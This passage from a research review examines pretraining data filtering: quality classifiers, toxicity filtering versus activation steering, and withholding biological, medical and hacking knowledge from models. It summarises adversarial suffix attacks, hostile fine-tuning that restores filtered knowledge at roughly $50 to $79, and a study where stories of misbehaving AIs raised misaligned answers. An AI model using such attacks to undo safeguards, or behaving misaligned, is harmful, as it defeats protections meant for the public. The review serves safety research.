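| Quality classifier, top 40% | 2.67 | 50.2% | 0.637 | 51.5% |
| Random | 2.73 | 47.7% | 0.645 | 49.3% |

Selecting pages with the quality classifier gave the best accuracy but a higher loss on code than selecting for variety. Adding code reduced the gap in code loss from about 4% to 2%, and the same pattern appeared with two other code datasets. Ma and colleagues conclude that quality filtering leaves out too much code. But the quality-filtered models still predicted code better than models trained on randomly selected pages with no quality filter.

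Longpre and colleagues similarly found that quality filtering improved answers to biomedical questions, even though biomedical writing gets low quality scores. Developers can also easily make up for missing code by adding large collections of it, but they have no comparable supply of text for most dialects.

A quality classifier can accept kinds of text that are missing from its reference set. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, researchers trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to select French pages. Its ranking closely matched that of a classifier trained on French, with a correlation of 0.88, and a model trained on its selection scored slightly higher on average than one trained on the French classifier's selection. The classifier's embeddings came from a model that had trained on about 100 languages,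 including French. The classifier may also have relied on formatting that good pages share across languages.

A direct test of the two defaults would use one classifier and a separate measure of how much each document differs from the classifier's training examples. Two filters would treat familiar documents identically, but one would drop unfamiliar documents and the other would keep them. Researchers would match the amount of text left, train a model on each version, and test both models on dialect, forum posts, specialist notation and newer writing, before and after post-training. Nobody appears to have run this comparison. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares filtered and unfiltered crawls, but its main comparisons measure loss on three fairly clean datasets, so they don't show how well the filtered models predict the pages that the filters removed.

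## Recognising toxic text and steering away from it

Many developers filter toxic text out of pretraining data, but a model that has read few insults may fail to recognise them. Moderation tools need to recognise abuse, as do assistants helping someone reply to it. Filtering might also make a model harder to steer away from writing abuse itself. Several experiments support the claim about recognition, but the claim about steering rests mainly on one experiment with small models.

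### Meta's reasons for leaving toxic text in

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta did little safety filtering of the pretraining data for Llama 2, a family of models with downloadable weights. It left out only some sites that held a lot of personal information. Meta wanted people to be able to use the model for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and to avoid accidentally removing text about some demographic groups. It also expected the model to need fewer examples in safety training than if the data had been filtered more heavily.

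Meta's English data contained little toxic text to remove. A classifier gave about 0.2% of a sample of documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. It scored each line separately and averaged the scores, so a long page with one toxic paragraph would probably have scored low.

The Llama 2 base models were no less toxic than their rivals. On Toxigen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, they produced toxic text 21 to 26% of the time, compared with 15% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Falcon, which was trained on RefinedWeb. Meta speculated that its light filtering might be the reason. It also reported that models trained on less heavily filtered data had needed fewer safety examples, but gave no figures. It cited papers by Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, among others, in support, but neither group tested safety training on models with differently filtered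 pretraining data.

Meta had changed its practice by the following year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing adult sites, sites likely to contain unsafe content, and sites ranked as harmful under Meta's safety standards. Google reported in *Gemma 2* (2024) that it had done "considerable safety filtering" to make both its base and fine-tuned models less likely to produce harmful content. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, 25 times the share that Meta's classifier flagged. Although the classifiers and corpora differ, the gap suggests that many of the removed documents may have been only mildly toxic or harmless.

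### Why a rare concept might be hard to steer

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard, proposes a reason to keep toxic text in pretraining data, based on how a model represents concepts internally.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space, so an insult might lie further along a "toxicity" direction than a compliment does. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a model has to represent far more concepts. Experiments with tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that a network can fit in extra concepts by letting their directions overlap, which causes some interference. Overlap does the least damage between rare concepts, because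 they seldom occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, common concepts therefore tend to get directions that overlap less with others, while rare ones are easier to pack together.

Steering a model away from toxicity also affects other features whose directions overlap with the toxicity direction. Suppose a developer pushes a model 10 units away from toxicity. If the direction for informal spelling overlaps with the toxicity direction by 0.8, the model also moves 8 units away from informal spelling. If the overlap is 0.1, it moves only 1 unit.

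The Harvard researchers define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E<sub>i</sub>* = max<sub>*j* ≠ *i*</sub> |*v<sub>i</sub>* · *v<sub>j</sub>*|.

Each *v* is a direction vector of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another.

They tested the idea on a toy transformer (the design behind most language models) with four dimensions. Its training data came from three rules, which each cycled through the same four symbols in a different way. Each combination of a rule and a symbol counted as a concept, so the model had to fit 12 directions into four dimensions. No arrangement can keep all 12 entanglements below 0.43. The researchers then made one rule rarer than the others, varied how much data it supplied, and trained ten models on each mixture.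 When the rule was rare, its concepts were more entangled than the rest. As its data increased, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other concepts, about 0.8.

By analogy, a model trained on filtered text might represent toxicity in a direction that it also uses for unrelated things. Some evidence from real models suggests that frequency in the training data matters. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) studied facts that pair two names, such as a country and its capital. In a 7-billion-parameter model, simple directions for these facts consistently formed once the two names had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family needed about 4,000 appearances. If toxicity works the same way, larger models may need fewer examples of it, though a fact about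 two names is much narrower than a concept like toxicity.

### Adding 4chan to C4

To test this on language models, the Harvard researchers pretrained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 fixed so that adding toxic text would not displace ordinary text. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture with different random seeds.

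The researchers treat C4 as almost completely clean. Welbl and colleagues report that Perspective gives 0.6% of its documents a toxicity score of at least 0.5, so the experiment compares data containing a little toxic text with data containing a lot.

As the 4chan share rose, the models became steadily better at classifying Toxigen statements, but their general ability hardly changed. After equal amounts of training, accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% without 4chan, 32.8% with a 20% share and 31.4% with a 25% share. Random guessing would score 25%, so all of these models are weak.

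The researchers next used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to look for a toxicity direction inside the models. OLMo-1B has 384 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers trained a probe on each head to distinguish toxic Toxigen statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on C4 alone. More heads also reached high accuracy, which matters more for steering.

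The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 were toxic in the model trained on 4chan, compared with about six in the other model. The probe result is consistent with a cleaner toxicity direction, but the average gain is small. They also did not measure entanglement in these models, as they had in the toy model.

### Steering the models

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. The researchers used a version called inference-time intervention. They chose the 30 attention heads with the most accurate probes and, at each token, shifted those heads' activity in the direction the probes associated with harmless text. Larger shifts suppress toxicity more but also disturb the rest of the model's behaviour more.

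They also tried three methods that don't directly change the model's internal activity: a prompt asking for respectful text; supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

The table compares models trained on data containing no 4chan text with models trained on data containing 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is Perspective's score, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of Toxigen prompts. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a rise suggests damage to the model's general ability.

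| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
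| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after each treatment it was the less toxic of the two. Weak steering lowered its toxicity score to 16.25 with almost no increase in loss. The model trained without 4chan data scored higher than that even under strong steering, which raised its loss by 0.28.

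Strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, an 84% increase in perplexity. Its toxicity score may therefore be very low partly because some of its text no longer makes much sense.

Steering worked less impressively on RealToxicityPrompts, the excerpts from web pages that Longpre and colleagues also used. The two models were about equally toxic at roughly the same loss. The model without 4chan scored 13.33 at a loss of 2.88 with strong steering, and the 4chan model scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 with medium steering. The researchers had trained the probes on Toxigen, which may be why steering helped the 4chan model more on that test.

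The DPO result is harder to attribute to a difference in loss, because the two models had nearly the same loss after training. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model scored 13.02 and the other scored 29.67, a wider gap than on Toxigen. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model's advantage was only about 2 points on either test. Both methods used general instruction and preference data rather than examples chosen to reduce toxicity, so dedicated safety training might give different results. The researchers also didn't vary the number of training examples, so they didn't test Meta's claim that an unfiltered model needs fewer.

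Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the pretraining data. It rose again at higher shares but stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan. With DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15%. Shared directions alone don't explain the rise, since more toxic text should keep making the direction cleaner. It may happen because the base model becomes more toxic faster than it becomes easier to steer. The researchers advise developers to find the right amount by experiment and describe the 25% share as deliberately exaggerated.

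Another test used an automated attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Without steering, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on the 4chan model and 80% on the other model. Strong steering reduced this to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the other. With 200 requests per model, the 7.5-point difference between the steered models could easily be chance.

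### Reasons for caution

The models were small and trained on little text, and all the added toxic text came from 4chan, an extreme forum with its own slang, layout and favourite subjects. The models may therefore have learned a direction for 4chan's style as well as one for toxicity. Steering a model away from that style would lower its toxicity score without showing that it represented toxicity any better. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text to another model's training data would have helped separate style from toxicity.

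The researchers also chose the 10% model because it had the lowest toxicity after steering, so its scores probably overstate the gain slightly. Perspective defined toxicity for the experiment and scored the results, and the Harvard paper reports no human ratings. A Perspective score is a reasonable first measure but becomes less reliable when models rarely write anything toxic. Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75. People considered most of these continuations harmless when strong measures had been taken to reduce the model's toxicity.

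No one appears to have repeated the 4chan experiment. An exact repetition will soon be difficult, because Jigsaw is closing Perspective.

### When filtering and steering add up

Welbl and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They tested whether filtering the training data still helped when combined with two methods applied after training. One was PPLM, which steers a model's internal activity using a simple toxicity classifier. The other was an output filter that generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate classifier rated very unlikely to be toxic. If none qualified, it used the one rated least toxic.

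The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5. The filtered model was trained with the strictest filter.

| Later method | Toxic prompts, unfiltered | Toxic prompts, filtered | Harmless prompts, unfiltered | Harmless prompts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 41% | 44% | 17% |
| PPLM steering | 76% | 37% | 25% | 9% |
| Output filter | 31% | 8% | 5% | 1% |
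| Both | 23% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

Filtering the data lowered toxicity whichever method the researchers applied afterwards, and it didn't make steering much less effective. On harmless prompts, PPLM cut the toxicity rate by 43% in the unfiltered model and 47% in the filtered one. On toxic prompts, the cuts were 13% in the unfiltered model and 10% in the filtered one. These similar reductions suggest that filtering didn't badly entangle the toxicity direction with other features.

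These results don't necessarily contradict the Harvard ones. Both groups started with C4, but Welbl and colleagues removed most of the small amount of toxic text it contained, while the Harvard researchers added a great deal. Toxicity after steering could be low in models trained on almost no toxic text, higher in models trained on a little, and low again in models trained on a lot. No experiment covers the whole range with one steering method.

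Human raters broadly confirmed that Welbl and colleagues' methods reduced toxicity. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model, and models with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human toxicity ratings too. With tweets as prompts, average human ratings without filtering were 0.11 for African American English and 0.10 for white-aligned English, and the strictest filter lowered both.

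The output filter alone reduced toxicity more than the strictest data filter did, and it required no change to the training data. But it can take more compute during generation, because the model may have to write several continuations for each one used.

Filtering made the models less familiar with toxic text. The strictest filter raised loss by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 on the most toxic ones. The F1 score of the toxicity classifier that PPLM trains on the model's internal activity also fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73. This agrees with the modest drop in toxicity identification in the 28-model study.

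### Learning to recognise toxic text without learning to write it

The trade-off between teaching a model to recognise toxic text and keeping it from writing such text may be partly avoidable. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, kept toxic text in the model's input but did not train the model to predict it. They took a nearly finished OLMo-1B, whose original data had gone through Dolma's toxicity filter, and trained it on another 4 billion tokens. About 5% of these tokens came from Reddit posts that the filter would have rejected.

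One version of their method masks the loss on toxic tokens, as Rathi and Radford did with medical ones. The model might still learn, for example, that an insult often comes before an angry reply or a moderator's warning. The other version penalises the model for expecting a toxic token. If the model gives such a token probability *p*, the penalty is

−log(1 − *p*).

With natural logarithms, this is 0.69 when *p* is one half and only 0.01 when *p* is 1%.

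The researchers ran each method three times and tested recognition with probes on a set of online comments. Ordinary training on the toxic posts improved recognition but made the model write much more toxic text. Both new versions improved recognition even more and produced much less toxic text than ordinary training did. The pattern remained after the researchers trained the models to follow instructions. However, the penalty made the model worse than the masked version at predicting harmless Reddit text.

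Wang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the 4chan experiment lacked, training another model on only the harmless sentences from the Reddit posts. This model did not get better at recognising toxicity, so familiarity with a forum's style doesn't seem to be enough to improve recognition. They did not test whether training on toxic text makes a model easier to steer.

### Reading about harm instead of reading harmful text

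A model may also be able to learn about toxic speech from text that describes or condemns it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. After post-training and further fine-tuning on mathematics problems, a model pretrained on raw data complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for a model pretrained only on pages that scored 0. Adding rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 lowered the rate to 33.6%. In one rewrite, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

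These figures cover harmful requests in general, not just toxic language. Keeping only the safest pages may also have narrowed the data in ways unrelated to harm. Still, the results from the rewrites suggest that a model can benefit from learning about a harm without being trained on the original text.

Several of the same researchers found a similar pattern in base models. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained one model only on safe text and others on safe text followed by a mixture that included rewritten harmful pages and refusals. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful prompts. Probes also separated safe from unsafe pages slightly better when the mixture started earlier, and better still when the researchers marked harmful text with a warning tag.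 Because the mixture included explanations and refusals, the result doesn't show that a model needs to be trained on raw abuse.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) also supports removing toxic text. It describes experiments on very small models whose training data contained 3.39% toxic or hateful sentences. Removing these sentences significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly worsened their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences worsened performance by a similar amount but reduced bias less. This suggests that performance fell because the models had less training text, and that the larger drop in bias came from removing toxic text.

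The Harvard researchers hoped that others would test their idea on traits besides toxicity. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how models behave after training on text about AI systems, found that adding stories of misbehaving AIs raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on one set of questions. This is similar to the 4chan experiment, where the base models became more toxic, but it doesn't show whether the added stories would make the behaviour easier to remove later.

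### How each filter affects the concept of toxicity

A strict allowlist filter may leave a model with few examples of toxicity as a side effect. A reference set of encyclopedia articles or school lessons contains few insults, so the classifier will tend to reject comment threads where people insult each other. The size of this effect depends on the reference set. The quality filter in the 28-model study slightly improved toxicity identification. Sam and colleagues note that selecting educational text tends to reduce toxicity, but that educational datasets still contain harmful examples.

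A blocklist filter for toxicity removes examples of toxic text, starting with the clearest ones. It can also remove text that would help a model understand those examples. A word list, for instance, drops both abuse that contains a slur and an article that quotes the slur to condemn it. A classifier that could reliably tell the two apart would leave the model with explanations of toxic speech but few examples of it, much as Maini and colleagues' rewriting does.

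If 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token corpus were toxic, a filter that caught 95% of the toxic text would still leave 1.5 billion toxic tokens. That is close to the 2 billion or so tokens of 4chan in the Harvard researchers' 10% mixture, and about seven times as much as the Reddit text that Wang and colleagues added. Merullo and colleagues' thresholds are numbers of occurrences, which suggests that large filtered corpora might still contain enough toxic text. Under the shared-directions explanation, how common a concept is relative to others matters more, and only about 0.01% of the filtered corpus would be toxic. The 4chan experiment can't show whether the number of toxic tokens or their share matters, because both rose together.

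The choice also depends on who will control the finished model. A company that offers a model only through its own service can apply steering or an output filter to everything the model writes. People who download a model's weights can leave both out, and without them a base model trained on a lot of 4chan text is more toxic.

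## Withholding dangerous technical knowledge

Developers who filter out toxic text usually still want the model to recognise an insult, but when they filter out knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon, they would rather the model didn't understand the subject at all. In models of up to about 7 billion parameters, filtering can come close to producing this ignorance with little loss of other abilities. Researchers disagree about how well it lasts once other people can retrain the model. Ignorance seems harder to achieve for skills such as hacking, which a model can learn partly from ordinary, useful text.

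### Why leaked documents matter more

Technical knowledge consists of particular facts, each of which may appear in only a few documents. A filter that removes 99 of the 100 papers describing a laboratory technique still leaves one that describes it. The same removal rate is more effective against abusive comments because a model learns much the same thing from each one. Removing 99% of them makes abuse rare in the data and probably rarer in the model's writing.

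The model may not learn the technique from one leaked paper, or even a few, judging by Merullo and colleagues' threshold of about 1,000 appearances for pairs of names. But the threshold was lower in the larger of their two models, and developers often repeat high-quality text, so a leak that is harmless in a small model could matter in a large one.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model is an attractive safeguard because it doesn't rely on the model refusing requests. *Deep Ignorance* points out that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help to someone building one, even if it never refuses. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because their developers can't monitor how people use the downloaded copies or recall them.

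### Biology without the dangerous parts

*Deep Ignorance* trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from the DCLM web dataset, and the last 50 billion were annealing data. One model trained on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter used the word list alone throughout, which removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. The "weak" filter differed only in the annealing data, where it added the classifier and removed about half as many documents as the strong filter.

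The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, and the researchers trained their models only far enough to pass 50%. They therefore made two versions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts. In one, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. In the other, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

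The filtered models did no better than chance when they were not shown the answer options. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The researchers saw no overall loss outside biology, either on 53 academic subjects from MMLU or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

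The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the same subjects, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific papers to make them wrong, then mixed the results into the annealing data. This did not improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology familiarised the models with the field's concepts, which helped them guess.

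### Attempts to restore the knowledge

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. To imitate a hostile user, the researchers fine-tuned their models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text the filter was meant to remove. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards.

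Safeguards can also fail by accident when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own documents. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. This may be the clearest practical advantage of filtering, since most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in weapons.

Another kind of attack changes a model's internal activity instead of its weights. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but did not work when the options were hidden. The researchers think the higher scores may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than from recovered knowledge.

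Filtering also gave no protection against information that someone supplies. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore find and use documents it never saw in training.

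Circuit breaking made it much harder for models to use the supplied text, and models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could read the documents directly, so the model may add little. A model that can explain the documents and work out how to combine them may add more. Companies that keep their weights private could make use of models' ability to draw on supplied text by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

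These results cover only one subject and fairly weak models without instruction training. The test measures factual knowledge and does not show whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. The researchers acknowledge that there may be better attacks on the models than the ones they tried.

### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain partly because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and larger models were trained on proportionally more text. They compared document filtering with two versions of token filtering, loss masking alone and removal, which also uses placeholders.

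They express the damage as a slowdown in compute:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text).

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal caused one of more than 7,000-fold. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a model with about 84 times fewer parameters. By this estimate, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million.

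The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because 21 million parameters is well below the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained. The comparison between the methods is more reliable. Token filtering reduced medical ability more than document filtering did at every model size, and both methods caused larger slowdowns in larger models.

Loss is a slightly unfair measure because masking directly removes training on medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore trained the largest models further to answer questions and tested them on exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Their scores did not drop noticeably in other sciences or the humanities, though token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

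The chat versions of these models also answered common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made answers about 10 times less correct according to the paper's text, or up to 20 times according to a chart caption. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a smaller effect.

To test how well filtering resists being undone, Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, a leading method for making a trained model unlearn a subject. They fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-parameter model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. Compared with RMU, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining compute, but RMU weakened with size faster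 than filtering did.

The token classifier made mistakes, yet the models still failed the exams, so a filter doesn't need to be perfect at this scale. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in a prompt. Filtering would then become more effective with model size up to a point and less effective beyond it. They argue that filtering would still help, because a model trained without the subject would have to reason about it at length before answering, which would give a monitoring program more to detect.

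### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result from an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool to keep the number of training examples equal.

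Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of error of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Nor did scores in mathematics at the chosen threshold, though those results were noisier.

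The filtered Anthropic model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter models fell to chance on the harder version of their test. The two results are hard to compare because the subjects, tests and filters all differed. The unfiltered Anthropic model also scored only 8.7 points above chance, which left little room to measure an effect.

A classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters pretraining data. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on machine-written documents because they had no labelled real ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Claude over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they tried using it as a second check after the small model. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly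 higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real pretraining documents differed too much from the test documents. They chose the small classifier alone and left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

### Filtering viral proteins

The least encouraging evidence on durability comes from biology models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, several universities and other organisations tested models that read sequences of amino acids instead of words. The models learn by filling in hidden amino acids, which teaches them patterns that help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Such predictions are useful in biotechnology but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers often release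 the weights of such models, and Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that these developers rely on data filtering to prevent misuse.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

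As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering mainly affected the targeted knowledge, and its effect grew with model size. The researchers measured how well each model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

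Most of the effect came from a small part of the data. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but in models of 650 million parameters it increased the loss on viral proteins by only about 60% more (0.161 nats, compared with 0.102). The increase was largely confined to the virus families that the researchers had removed. The models seem to have needed examples from a family to predict its proteins well, which suggests that restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could have some effect.

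Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences almost completely restored the lost performance. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations), which the researchers estimated would cost $47 to $79 in time on a high-end chip. Predictions about mutations recovered with less than half as much computation. Even fine-tuning on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, partly restored the ability to predict mutations in viral proteins. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles restored nothing, perhaps because those articles have less in common with specialist virology than non-viral proteins have with viral ones.

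The researchers trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the original models of this design. The damage from filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody has established how that skill relates to the risk of harm.

### Why the verdicts on durability differ

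*Deep Ignorance* presents filtering as highly resistant to tampering, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable, although the attacks they tested were about the same size. The table compares the hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* with the amount that restored the largest protein model. Some figures are estimates based on the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

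| | *Deep Ignorance* | Largest protein model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 3 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 315 billion |
| Fine-tuning tokens | 305 million | 0.8 to 1.3 billion |
| Fine-tuning as a share of pretraining | 0.06% | 0.25 to 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning compute (exaFLOPs) | 13 | 14 to 24 |
| Approximate cost | $50 | $47 to $79 |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single run of the *Deep Ignorance* attack costs $50. They interpret *Deep Ignorance* as showing that up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning are enough to recover the lost knowledge. By these figures, undoing the protein filter took at least as much computation as undoing the text filter.

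The verdicts therefore differ mainly because *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with post-training safeguards, which fail much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues judged it by whether an attacker could afford to undo it. These standards can lead to different verdicts because a safeguard can be ten times better than the alternatives and still cost less than $100 to remove.

The price doesn't include the work of finding the right data, which may matter more for text than for proteins. Protein sequences are mostly public and have labels identifying their organism. The text attack used papers that experts had already selected as relevant. Someone without that expertise might not know which papers to collect, and non-experts are the people who would benefit most from a model's help. The price also applies only to an attacker who already knows how to fine-tune a model.

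Filters could become more expensive to undo as models grow. In the protein models, the computation needed for recovery rose three- to sixfold as the models grew from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, roughly in line with their size. If that trend continued, undoing a filter in a trillion-parameter model would cost about $16,000 to $26,000, which would deter some individuals but few well-funded groups. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates a long way from only two model sizes.

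As models grew, recovery took a larger share of the pretraining text in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models but a smaller share in Rathi and Radford's models. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which may explain part of the difference.

### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's internal test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

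Removing the hacking material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. This undid only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that K3.1 Pro's extra training had added to K3's score.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's explanation that the model's hacking skill came from security content scattered through the general mid-training data (text used between the main pretraining and post-training) and from security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages but kept general coding tasks. The remaining skill may have come from those tasks, since finding a flaw in order to exploit it takes much the same understanding as finding it in order to fix it. Filtering out text about hacking can't remove that understanding without also making the model a worse programmer.

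Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so this was not a clean test of pretraining filtering. The cuts came after K3's original pretraining, by which time the model may already have learned a lot about security. Removing the same material from the start might have had a larger effect. Still, the result shows that a highly capable model keeps a strong hacking ability when the material is removed late.

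Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid making open-weight models better at hacking than the best closed ones, rather than eliminate the skill entirely. According to Maier, the company thinks open access also helps people who defend software. K3.1 Pro scored lower in Moonshot's internal test than DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%.

### Whether an allowlist would leak less

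An allowlist filter might exclude dangerous documents that a detector misses, such as those in a language the detector wasn't trained on. But common allowlist filters select for quality, so they may keep well-written scientific papers, which contain a lot of dangerous technical knowledge.

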